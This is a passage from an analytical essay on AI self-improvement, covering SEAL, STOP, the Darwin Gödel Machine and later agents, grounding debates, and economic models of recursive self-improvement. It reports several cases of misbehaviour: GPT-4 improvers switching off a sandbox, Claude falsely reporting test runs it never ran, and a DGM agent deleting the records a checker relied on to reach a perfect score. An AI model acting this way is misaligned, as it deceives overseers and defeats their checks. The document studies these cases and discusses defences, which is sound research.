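Lindsey found that words can influence a model's internal state. He asked models to copy an unrelated sentence while thinking about aquariums, and their activations resembled the vector for aquariums more closely than when he told them not to think about aquariums. In Opus 4.1, the resemblance disappeared by the final layer, so the model could copy the sentence without mentioning aquariums. However, the words were a user's instruction rather than the model's description of itself, and Lindsey notes that following the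 instruction may not require introspection.

### SEAL, a model that writes its own training data

Researchers made all the changes in these experiments, and the changes lasted only until the trial ended. SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), a system by Zweiger and colleagues, makes lasting changes to a model's weights. The model writes a "self-edit", consisting of training examples and sometimes training settings. An ordinary program then uses the self-edit to fine-tune the model, which never reads or edits its weights directly.

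Their main test was whether Qwen2.5-7B could learn facts from passages of text and remember them when the passages were no longer in its context. One round of SEAL training works like this:

1. The model receives a passage and a request to list its implications. If the passage states that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of construction, the model might write that work began in 1924.
2. A program fine-tunes the model on the passage and the implications. To save time, it trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.
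3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Another model, GPT-4.1, compares the answers with reference answers.
4. The program repeats this for five self-edits on each of 50 passages, testing each self-edit three times. It keeps the self-edit with the best average score for each passage.
5. It then fine-tunes the model from step 1 to write the 50 winning self-edits when given their passages. This makes the model better at writing self-edits, and the next round starts from the improved model.

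After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested the model on 974 questions about 200 new passages. The model learned the passages either one at a time, starting afresh for each, or all together. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training before the questions | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
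| The passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, so the form of the training data matters. SEAL's self-edits worked better than the untrained model's in both settings, and the gains carried over to passages not used in its training. Their advantage over GPT-4.1's implications with single passages is only 0.7 points, or about seven questions, which is too small to mean much. The advantage is larger with 200 passages, where GPT-4.1's implications did worse than even the untrained model's.

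Changing the prompt raised the score more than SEAL's training did. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing implications, it scored 49.4% with single passages, compared with 47.0% for SEAL with the original prompt. Combining the better prompt with SEAL training raised the score to 55.6%. But people wrote the better prompt, and the model could not change its prompt in these experiments.

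### Choosing training settings

The second test used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. Here a self-edit specified fine-tuning settings, such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and whether to add rotated or resized copies of the examples.

After SEAL training on 11 puzzles, 72.5% of the model's self-edits led to a correct answer on 8 new ones, compared with 20% before. Without fine-tuning, the model solved none of the puzzles. Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve with suitable settings, and a human-designed configuration solved all of them. The percentages come from only 40 attempts, five per puzzle. The model learned to choose much better settings from the available options, but it did not find a better method than people already had.

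### Cost, forgetting and levelling off

Testing a self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because the program has to fine-tune the model and then test it on questions. One round with 50 passages requires 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 tests, which take about six hours on two H100 processors. Lenat faced a similar difficulty with Eurisko, where testing a heuristic took much more work than testing an ordinary concept.

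The model also loses some of what it has learned. Zweiger and colleagues updated it on one passage after another and, after each update, tested it on all the earlier ones. Its accuracy on those gradually fell but did not collapse. The reward in SEAL's training depends only on the current passage, so a self-edit is not penalised for damaging older knowledge. Zweiger and colleagues suggest adding such a penalty, which would require still more testing for every self-edit.

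Most of the gains came in the first round of training. With the rewriting prompt, the first round added 5.9 percentage points and the second added 0.3. With a prompt for a long list of implications, the first round added 3.1 points and the second lost 0.6. Gains with the original prompt were steadier, at 4.0 and 3.3 points, but Zweiger and colleagues report diminishing returns after that. A model that writes better self-edits starts the next round from a better position, but these two rounds show no sign of the accelerating improvement that Good's argument requires.

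SEAL's evaluator also limits which texts the model can train on, because each passage needs questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the passage, which would let it learn from unlabelled text. But the model would then influence its own score, and might learn to ask easy questions.

It is debatable how much SEAL depends on the model being its own teacher. How well a self-edit works depends on the weights of the model it will train, so SEAL tests self-edits on the current model instead of reusing old scores. This lets the model learn which texts suit its weights without reading the weights. But Zweiger and colleagues point out that a separate teacher model could learn to write the training data in the same way.

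### Networks that change their own weights directly

Zweiger and colleagues connect SEAL with earlier research on self-referential networks. In a 1992 thought experiment, Schmidhuber described a neural network with special inputs and outputs for examining and changing its own weights. In 2022, Irie, Schlag, Csordás and Schmidhuber built a practical version called the self-referential weight matrix.

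Their matrix, a grid of weights, converts each input into an output, two patterns and a step size. It then changes itself so that its response to the first pattern moves towards its response to the second, by an amount that depends on the step size. Conventional training sets the initial weights, and after that the matrix determines its own changes at every step. This is much more direct than SEAL's self-modification, but the changes are just numbers, while people can read SEAL's self-edits before anyone trains a model on them.

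*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) follows up on SEAL using the newer model Qwen3-8B. It defines a self-edit much more broadly than SEAL does, as any executable procedure by which a system plans to change itself. Such a procedure could in principle collect new data or rewrite the scaffold around the model, but the paper limits self-edits to training data and settings, as SEAL does, because the full range of procedures would be very hard to search and test. The program that turns a self-edit into new weights also stays fixed.

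### The vector grounding problem

When SEAL learns about a bridge, it is unclear whether the word "bridge" means anything to the model. The network represents words as vectors, and training gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) extend Harnad's symbol grounding problem to neural networks by asking whether such vectors can be about things in the world independently of how people interpret them.

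Coelho Mollo and Millière think researchers use "grounding" for five relations. A word may connect to a thing in the world, to sensory representations such as images, to other words, to an understanding that two speakers share, or to entries in a database. They argue that only the first, which they call referential grounding, can solve the grounding problem, because the others connect one representation to another. Linking "horse" to an image of a horse, for example, does not explain what makes the image about horses. Harnad could answer that his system's images come from real horses, but he would then be relying on the images' causal link to the world.

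Drawing on philosophical theories of mental representation, they give two conditions for referential grounding. First, the representation must carry information about its object through some causal link. Second, learning or selection must have given it a function that it can fail to perform, since otherwise it could never be wrong. For instance, evolution selected certain cells in the visual cortex for responding to edges, so a cell that responds when there is no edge is in error.

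Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet the first condition through the people who wrote their training text. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium, but they can still talk about it because their words connect to it through other speakers. A language model's words would connect to things in the same way.

The second condition is harder to meet, because the immediate function of a model's initial training is only to predict the next token, and a false sentence can be an accurate prediction. But developers often train models further on human rankings of their answers, and truthfulness is one of the usual criteria. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this further training gives the model the function of producing true statements, so a false one counts as a failure, though they do not claim that the model therefore understands anything.

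Sceptics can point to a thought experiment that Bender and Koller published in 2020. An octopus taps an underwater telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages and begins to answer in their place. It has never seen a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to have meaning only for the castaways. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail if someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière assume in their version that the octopus might never be detected, since language models often answer such questions plausibly.

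Both sides can agree that the model depends on people for its connection to coconuts, but they disagree about whether this is enough. Floridi and colleagues consider it a way of avoiding the grounding problem, while Coelho Mollo and Millière consider it a normal way for words to refer. The uranium example seems to me less helpful than they suggest. A person who has never seen uranium has probably handled other metals and felt heat, and can use this experience to understand a description of uranium, whereas a model trained only on text has no such experience to use.

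The argument from human rankings also has a weakness, because people reward statements they believe, and some of these are false. If persuasive falsehoods regularly rank above awkward truths, training may give the model the function of convincing people rather than telling them the truth. Checking answers against measurements would tie them more firmly to the world.

### Whether self-access adds meaning

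Concept injection does little to connect "bread" with actual bread. Lindsey obtained the injected vector from the model's response to the word, so a correct report connects the word with a pattern inside the network. Any link between that pattern and actual bread still depends on text that people wrote. Similarly, FOTOC's Sym7 named a state of the robot, and the robot could not use it to make a mistake about the room.

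Words for the model's own states are a better candidate, because the things they refer to are inside the machine, as in Sloman's example of the memory cell. When a model reports an "injected thought", an injection may well have caused the report, which would meet Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition. The second condition is less clearly met. Lindsey points out that his models never underwent concept injection during training, so they had no opportunity to learn to use the phrase for injections. Rivera and Africa's model had this opportunity during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning makes their result weaker evidence of a general ability to introspect, but it gives the model's reports a function that they can fail to perform.

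SEAL's training also provides a standard of correctness by rewarding self-edits that lead the model to match the reference answers. But this standard is only as accurate as the passage and the reference answers. If both give the wrong year for the bridge's opening, the training rewards the model for repeating the mistake. Any grounding SEAL provides comes from this standard and would be the same if a separate teacher model wrote the training data.

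## Coding agents that edit their own source code

SEAL changes a model's weights. A coding agent can instead rewrite the scaffold around the model, since it already edits programs. Researchers have built several such agents since 2023. Most use test results to decide which changes to build on, whereas a Gödel machine would need a proof.

### STOP, an improver applied to itself

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short program called an improver. The improver takes another program and a function that scores that program, prompts a language model for several better versions, scores each one and returns the best. Because the improver is also a program, it can be run on its own code, provided there is a way to score improvers.

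STOP scores an improver by running it on practice problems and averaging the scores of the solutions it produces. If û is this average and L is the language model, each round computes

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

so the improver from the previous round searches for its own replacement. The model, the problems and the scoring function never change.

In the main experiment, the practice problem was to find a hidden rule. Each example was a string of ten bits with a label that depended on whether the number of 1s in certain positions was odd or even, and a few labels were wrong. The average score on new examples rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. GPT-3.5 generally had reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. For instance, it proposed replacing random pieces of text with a small probability per line, which did little damage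 to a short solution but more to the longer improver. Self-editing can therefore make a program worse if the model behind it is too weak.

GPT-4's improvers mostly used known search methods, such as keeping the best few attempts and extending each one. One improver beat the original on five problems that were not used to develop it. It scored 75.1% on a standard logic problem, compared with 21.2% for the original, but only 22.1% compared with 20.6% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

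The scores were sometimes wrong. An early scoring function counted the matches between predictions and correct labels and divided by the number of examples. When a generated program returned its predictions in an array of a different shape from the labels, its accuracy came out at over 1000%. When the shapes differ, NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, can compare every prediction with every label. With 30 examples, that makes 900 comparisons, and if half match by chance, the "accuracy" is 450/30, or 1500%.

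Zelikman and colleagues also had GPT-4 write 10,000 revisions of the improver to see how many would switch off a sandbox, which restricts what the code may do. About 0.4% did, usually with a comment about efficiency. Adding a written warning did not lower the rate.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied self-editing to a complete coding agent. Their system, the DGM, keeps an archive of agents that starts with one. This first agent used the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The main measure of progress was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problem reports from Python projects. For each report, the agent has to change the project's code so that it passes tests the agent has not seen. A second benchmark, Polyglot, consists of shorter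 exercises in several programming languages.

The DGM ran for 80 cycles, each of which produced a new agent as follows:

1. A selection program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few children.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed, including the hidden tests. It suggests one general improvement and writes it up as a problem report.
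3. The parent implements the suggestion in its own codebase, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt another 140.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The chance of selection in the first step is proportional to

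w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After four working children its weight is 0.1, only about twice that of a childless agent that solves 20%. The search therefore keeps returning to agents that it has neglected. This proved useful, because the line that led to the best agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents.

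One edit in this lineage let the agent view selected lines of a file. Another added a command that replaces an exact piece of text and fails if that text occurs more than once. Many later agents descended from the version with this command. The DGM also made agents try again when a solution was empty or changed only the tests, and had them generate several solutions and use a model to pick the best. Human programmers had already built tools much like these.

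### How much the self-editing contributed

The best agent produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) solved 50.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the initial agent. OpenHands, a human-designed agent, solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same model. The DGM thus roughly matched a good human design, in a run that took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three altered versions. The table shows the highest percentage of sampled benchmark tasks that each one solved.

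| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive; the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The SWE-bench score rose by 30 points when agents edited themselves and by 19 when the original agent made every edit, so most of the gain did not require self-editing. The full run cost more than twice as much as the version without self-editing, which cost about $10,000. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, so the ten-point gap on that benchmark is probably not just luck.

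More direct evidence also shows that the agents became better at editing. In the full DGM, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every edit. The archive affected scores even more than self-editing did. Without it, each new version had to build on the last edit, even if it was bad.

The best scores are somewhat too high, because choosing the best of many agents favours those that were lucky on the test. On a sample of 50 tasks, an agent whose true success rate is 30% will typically score 6 or 7 points above or below that. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the sample used in the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent's score hardly changed, from 14.0% on the sample to 14.2% on the full benchmark.

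Some improvements carried over to other models and another benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, they solved 23.0% and 33.0%. The best SWE-bench agent also did well on Polyglot, where it solved 28.9% of the exercises. The best Polyglot agent helped other models less, raising each Claude model's Polyglot score by little more than one percentage point, or about three exercises.

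### A perfect score from a defeated check

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes claimed to have run a project's tests, and described the results, when it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to look for scaffolds that would prevent this. They scored each new agent with a program that used the scaffold's records to detect false reports.

One agent reached the maximum score of 2 after only two edits. It had removed the records that the check depended on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still make false reports, but the check could no longer detect them. This resembles H59, the heuristic that raised its standing in Eurisko by claiming credit for others' discoveries. Another agent scored 1.67 without defeating the check, and some of the edits in its lineage deleted claims about tools the model had not used.

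Hiding the checking program from the agents while they edited themselves made cheating less common but did not prevent it. Zhang and colleagues suggest building in a part that the agent cannot modify, which can evaluate the rest and halt it. Lenat did something similar with Eurisko.

### Choosing what to edit and what to learn from

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison presented SICA in 2025, at about the same time as the DGM. In SICA, a single agent solves coding problems and edits its whole codebase, always building on the best version so far. The table includes a DGM variant that imitates this approach by always choosing the best parent. The approach can get stuck because a larger gain may require an edit that first lowers the score.

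SICA and the DGM both rely on the assumption that an agent that is better at benchmark tasks will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing agents' scores with their descendants' performance. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44 for the measures that the two older systems use, so a lower-scoring agent may have better descendants than a higher-scoring one.

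The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) therefore judges an agent by its whole clade, which means the agent and all its descendants. It adds up their passed and failed tests:

estimated value = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

For example, agent A passes 6 of 10 tests, but its two children pass 4 and 2. Agent B passes only 4, but its children pass 6 and 8. A's clade has a value of 12/30, or 40%, and B's 18/30, or 60%, so the HGM is more likely to edit B next. It chooses partly at random, so that agents with few results also get a chance. It can also stop testing a poor agent after a few tasks, whereas the DGM tests each new agent on a fixed set.

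The HGM's estimate correlated with later success at 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. Its best agent solved 56.67% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.33% and 50% for the two older systems, and the search used 2.38 times less processor time. Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew a clade's future value exactly could imitate a Gödel machine. This result assumes that proofs use no resources, tests are repeatable and only the final agent matters.

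The HGM chooses better parents than the DGM but, like the DGM, diagnoses faults from one failed task at a time. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the editing agent more evidence. Their system, the MGM, can compare an agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. The archive already contains these attempts, so the comparison needs no further tests.

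If an agent fails a task because it lacks one of the five abilities the task requires, the failure alone leaves five possible causes. If the agent also fails a second task that shares only two of those abilities, and the same fault caused both failures, only two possible causes remain. An edit that targets one of these at random has a one in two chance of targeting the right cause, instead of one in five.

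Liu and colleagues prove that such comparisons help in a simplified model and confirm this in simulations with equal budgets. But the proof assumes that the comparisons are sound. If two failures have different causes, an agent that looks for a common one could fix the wrong thing. The results with real agents are therefore more important. With a model from the Qwen family, the MGM raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though a model that strong might also do well with a simpler scaffold.

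In the DGM, the program that manages the archive and selects parents stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues noted that an agent could edit this program too, but expected the search for a better one to require far more computing. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, moves partway toward this by putting the code that solves tasks and the code that makes improvements in one editable program. Such a system can change how it looks for improvements, but the benefit may appear only several edits later.

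These systems mostly edit a copy and then start it, but some agents change while they are running. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), *Gödel Agent* uses monkey patching, which replaces parts of a program in memory while it runs. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while it works on a task. This is closer to 3-Lisp, where a program's changes affected the computation already in progress.

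### Editing without task scores

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, asked whether an agent could improve without attempting any benchmark tasks along the way. Their method, ELITE, has five steps in each round:

1. The agent reads its own source code and proposes seven improvements, each of which addresses a particular weakness.
2. It implements each improvement separately, starting from the same parent.
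3. Ordinary programs check that the seven new versions compile, load and have the required parts.
4. The language model reads the versions that pass and decides which changes would work together. It then writes a new agent that combines them.
5. If the new agent passes a stricter check, which includes running its main functions, it becomes the next parent. Otherwise the old parent stays.

The third and fifth steps run code but do not measure how well the agent solves problems. In one case, the model combined a change that let the agent read a command's full output with another that told it whether the command had succeeded.

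Ren and colleagues ran ELITE, the DGM and the HGM three times each with the same starting agent and the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DGM and HGM guided their search with 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved and the time and cost of the search.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
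| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 43.2 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 4.9 | $8 |

The SWE-bench Pro column favours the DGM and HGM because it uses the same tasks that guided their search. Even so, ELITE is less than three points behind, which is a gap of less than two tasks at 1.7 points each. The DGM and HGM gained almost nothing on the other two benchmarks, which were new to all three methods. This casts doubt on the earlier claim that the DGM's improvements are general. Perhaps the first DGM run found general improvements because its weaker model gained so much from better editing tools, while most of the improvements left to find with the stronger model in the new run were specific to the test.

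Results from a variant of ELITE support the idea that task scores encourage this kind of narrow improvement. The variant tested each of the seven versions on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best instead of combining them. Its score on that benchmark rose to 91.7%, but it solved only 70.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and 62.0% of the Polyglot exercises. Ren and colleagues ran this variant only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

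ELITE still needs a standard for judging changes. That standard probably comes from the language model, which was trained on a lot of text about software. It can fail, as in one run where two of the five accepted updates lowered the SWE-bench Pro score and ELITE had no way to detect this.

### What the systems leave unchanged

| System | What it rewrites | How it chooses what to build on | What stays fixed, besides the language model |
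| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STOP | The improver | Average score on practice problems | The problems and the scoring function |
| SICA | The agent's code | Highest benchmark score | The benchmark |
| DGM | The agent's code | Benchmark score and number of children | The benchmark, archive rules and diagnosis |
| HGM | The agent's code | Test results of the whole clade | The benchmark and search rules |
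| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the improvement procedure | Task results | The tasks |
| MGM | The agent's code | Test results of the whole clade | The benchmark, search rules and types of comparison |
| ELITE | The agent's code | The model's reading of the code, after basic checks | The checks and the five-step procedure |

Most of these systems keep the evaluator fixed so that an agent cannot raise its score by changing the test. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, another 2026 system, changes its evaluation criteria during the search. This might prevent agents from adapting too closely to one test, but it makes early and late scores harder to compare.

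### Flaws in SWE-bench Verified

A fixed test can also be wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed to solve. It found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

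Bad tests make an agent look worse than it is, and remembered solutions make it look better, so a score of 50% does not show that an agent can solve half of such problems. The DGM's rise from 20% to 50% is more informative, because the first and last agents used the same model, with the same memory. But part of the rise could still come from a better scaffold helping the model use solutions it remembers.

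Selection can add to the problem because, if a test accepts only one of several correct solutions, the search will favour agents that happen to produce that one. The DGM was especially exposed to this because o1 read the hidden tests before suggesting edits. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits and found no sign that agents had stored answers to particular tests, but an edit can look general and still suit the quirks of a benchmark.

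High scores are the hardest to interpret. If the tests for about 82 problems reject correct solutions, an agent that solves every problem correctly may score only about 84%. To score higher, it would have to match the tests' unstated requirements by luck or from memory. Remembered solutions may affect Polyglot scores less, since Zhang and colleagues consider that benchmark less likely to appear in training data.

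### Whether the gains compound

The DGM provides some evidence that gains compound, since its edited agents broke their successors less often than the original agent did. But the HGM's correlations suggest that much of what raises a benchmark score does not help with further self-improvement. For example, a more convenient tool for running tests may help an agent fix other people's programs without improving how it chooses edits to its own code.

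In one ELITE run, progress slowed quickly after the first accepted update, which raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four together added only 5.0 points. Equal gains become harder as scores approach 100%, but that explains only part of the slowdown, since the first update eliminated 54% of the failures and the next four eliminated only 27% of those that remained. Progress was steadier, though it also showed no sustained acceleration, when Ren and colleagues started from mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5. The score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after one accepted update, 80.0% after three and 83.3% after six.

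Comparisons at equal cost are rare. The DGM cost more than twice as much as the version in which the original agent made every edit, and nobody tested how far that version would get with another $12,000. Zhang and colleagues report that its progress had slowed, so more money might not have closed the gap. Ren and colleagues compared the DGM and HGM more fairly, with each attempting about 800 tasks during the search. The HGM finished 1.6 points ahead with DeepSeek and 1.7 points behind with a Qwen model. Each difference is about one task, so the advantage of judging agents by their descendants was much smaller here than in the HGM's own tests.

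Scaffold edits may not be able to overcome the limits of the underlying language model. The DGM's best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ren and colleagues' starting agent solved 64.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash before any self-editing, although on a different sample of tasks. However, a newer model does not always help by itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the DGM's starting scaffold and outperformed it only with the improved tools.

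### Running code as feedback

Claude invented a test report in which all six tests passed, and nothing in the report's wording showed that it was false. Running the tests gives a result that does not depend on what the model expects, so the result can correct the model.

Even basic checks of this kind make a large difference. When Ren and colleagues removed ELITE's checks, its average score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 85.6% to 59.4%, slightly below the starting agent's score. The language model could still read and reason about every version, but that was not enough to keep broken code out. Eurisko also had to run its altered code to find which edits caused errors.

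Running code also connects some of an agent's symbols to what they stand for. When a DGM agent outputs the name of its text-replacement command, the machine changes a file, which is the kind of link Sloman had in mind. If the agent wrongly believes that a piece of text occurs only once, the command returns an error and the agent can correct its belief. Agents with the command tended to solve more tasks and have more descendants, so the search kept the command because of what it does. This arguably meets Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition, that selection has given a representation a function it can fail to perform. The language model's weights do not change, so what the agent learns from an error lasts beyond the task only if an edit stores it in the scaffold.

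This grounding covers files, commands and the behaviour of programs, but not what people want from those programs, which the agent learns only through tests and written descriptions. STOP's scoring function reported an accuracy of over 1000% without raising an error, and only a person who knew what accuracy means could tell that the number was absurd. Similarly, suppose a test for the payroll program expects a salary of 3,000 when the employee's contract specifies 3,200. An agent that makes the program pay 3,000 will pass the test every time, and the mistake will go unnoticed until somebody checks the contract.

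## AI laboratories whose models write the code for the next models

Agents that edit their scaffolds leave the language model inside them unchanged, so the model's weaknesses limit how far they can improve. Companies that train language models can also replace the model. They now use coding agents to write much of their software, including programs that help train the next model.

### One turn of the loop

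Training code prepares text, adjusts a network's weights and measures the result. When a model helps to write this code, one turn of the loop goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers choose a goal, such as a model that makes fewer mistakes on long tasks, and set a budget for computing power.
2. The current model, working as a coding agent, reads the existing training code and changes it.
3. The agent trains small networks with the changed code, compares the results and revises the code.
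4. Researchers decide which changes to use in the next large training run.
5. That run produces new weights, and the laboratory tests the new model.
6. The new model takes over the coding work.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. The newer part is how much of steps 2 and 3 a model can do alone. Business Standard describes a project in which Anthropic gave its Claude agents an unsolved safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had made modest progress in about a week. The agents came close to solving the problem in just over 800 hours of combined running time. People chose the problem and defined what counted as a good answer, and the agents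 designed every experiment within those limits.

An agent in this loop can read and rewrite the training code and read the results of its experiments. Its own weights stay fixed while it works, and people control the goal, the budget and the final decision. The experiments test each change only on a small scale, because training a leading model costs billions of dollars. A change that helps a small network may not help a large one.

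### What counts as the self

Strictly speaking, a model that writes its successor's training code has not modified itself. If Claude improves a training program today, the improvement will shape a successor with different weights but will not make the current Claude any better. In SEAL, by contrast, the same model wrote the training data and learned from it.

The term "self-improvement" fits better if the "self" is the whole laboratory, including its people, models, code and machines. A laboratory that improves its training code changes how it will work next year. But most companies could then claim to improve themselves, so the more interesting question is how much of the work still depends on people.

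In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that what counts as the "self" depends on where one draws the boundary around the system. According to a technical paper he cites, every improvement loop assumes that some signal can replace human judgement. If the boundary is drawn around the coding step, that signal might be a test that the code passes or fails, but nobody has a comparable signal for whether a research direction is worth a year's work.

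He also compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own speaker until the sound turns into noise. Today's agents are usually copies of one model, so they tend to converge on similar ideas, while repeated improvement needs variety. This is a good objection to a fully closed loop, but it applies less to the loop above, where experiments can show that the agents are wrong and people can redirect them. Experiments only rule out bad ideas and do not supply new ones, however, so the objection gets stronger as people let the agents choose more of the experiments.

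The laboratories do not agree on what recursive self-improvement means. In June 2026 Anthropic defined it as requiring full autonomy. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined it as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", according to an Associated Press report in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. By that definition it is already driving progress. Elon Musk said in March that each of xAI's Grok models is built by the one before it, with people still involved. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a paper by a Chinese group that ranks systems on five levels, starting with mostly human-led development, rather than drawing a single dividing line.

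Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, mostly set aside the term "recursive self-improvement" and study self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up progress in AI while the number of human researchers, the computing power and other outside inputs stay the same. Neither their question nor Good's argument depends on whether a successor is the same "self" as its predecessor.

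### How the pace depends on research effort

Software quality here means how little computing power a training run needs to reach a given performance. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings of software quality, or one every nine months.

Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose that AI supplies all the effort, and that doubling software quality doubles the research effort per month, because the same chips can then do twice as much AI work.

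1. To double software quality, the laboratory has to multiply its total effort by 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
3. Software quality is now twice as high, so the effort also arrives twice as fast.
4. Each doubling time is therefore the last one multiplied by 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1).

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

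| r | Second doubling | Third doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months |

With r at 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that any number of them fit into about 41 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of result, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. Real software has limits, so the formula must fail at some point. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that an explosion starting with GPT-6 could improve efficiency 100,000-fold (about 17 doublings), and that diminishing returns might end it before then.

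A single number hides two separate obstacles. The growth model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the rate of progress proportional to

R^λ × A^(1 − β)

where R is research output and A is the level of technology. If λ is less than 1, researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. A larger β means that new ideas get harder to find faster. In these terms r is λ/β, and the formula for doubling times assumes that λ is 1. Suppose instead that λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25. Then r is still 2, but the doubling time falls from 12 months to 10.1 and then 8.5, so two doublings bring about the same speed-up that one did before. Duplication slows the acceleration here but does not reverse it.

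### Estimates of r

Under steady growth, r is the number of doublings of software quality per year divided by the number of doublings of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collect published estimates of both. For effort, they report that staff numbers at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the total supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. If research effort as a whole tripled each year, the estimates of software progress give these values:

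| What the estimate covers | Software gain per year | Implied r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial training, for the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Initial training | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| The whole training process, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| The whole training process, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

If effort only doubled each year, every value would be about 1.6 times as high. The estimates therefore fall on both sides of 1, where progress in the model changes from slowing down to speeding up. The records of effort are also incomplete, because laboratories do not publish how much computing power they use to run AI systems that do research, and their staff numbers include many people who do no research.

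Cunningham and colleagues draw a firmer conclusion about a simpler loop, in which earlier discoveries make later ones easier and AI does none of the research. Studies of traditional industries and of software suggest that this loop alone does not sustain acceleration, and that progress slows when the number of researchers is fixed.

### When part of the work stays slow

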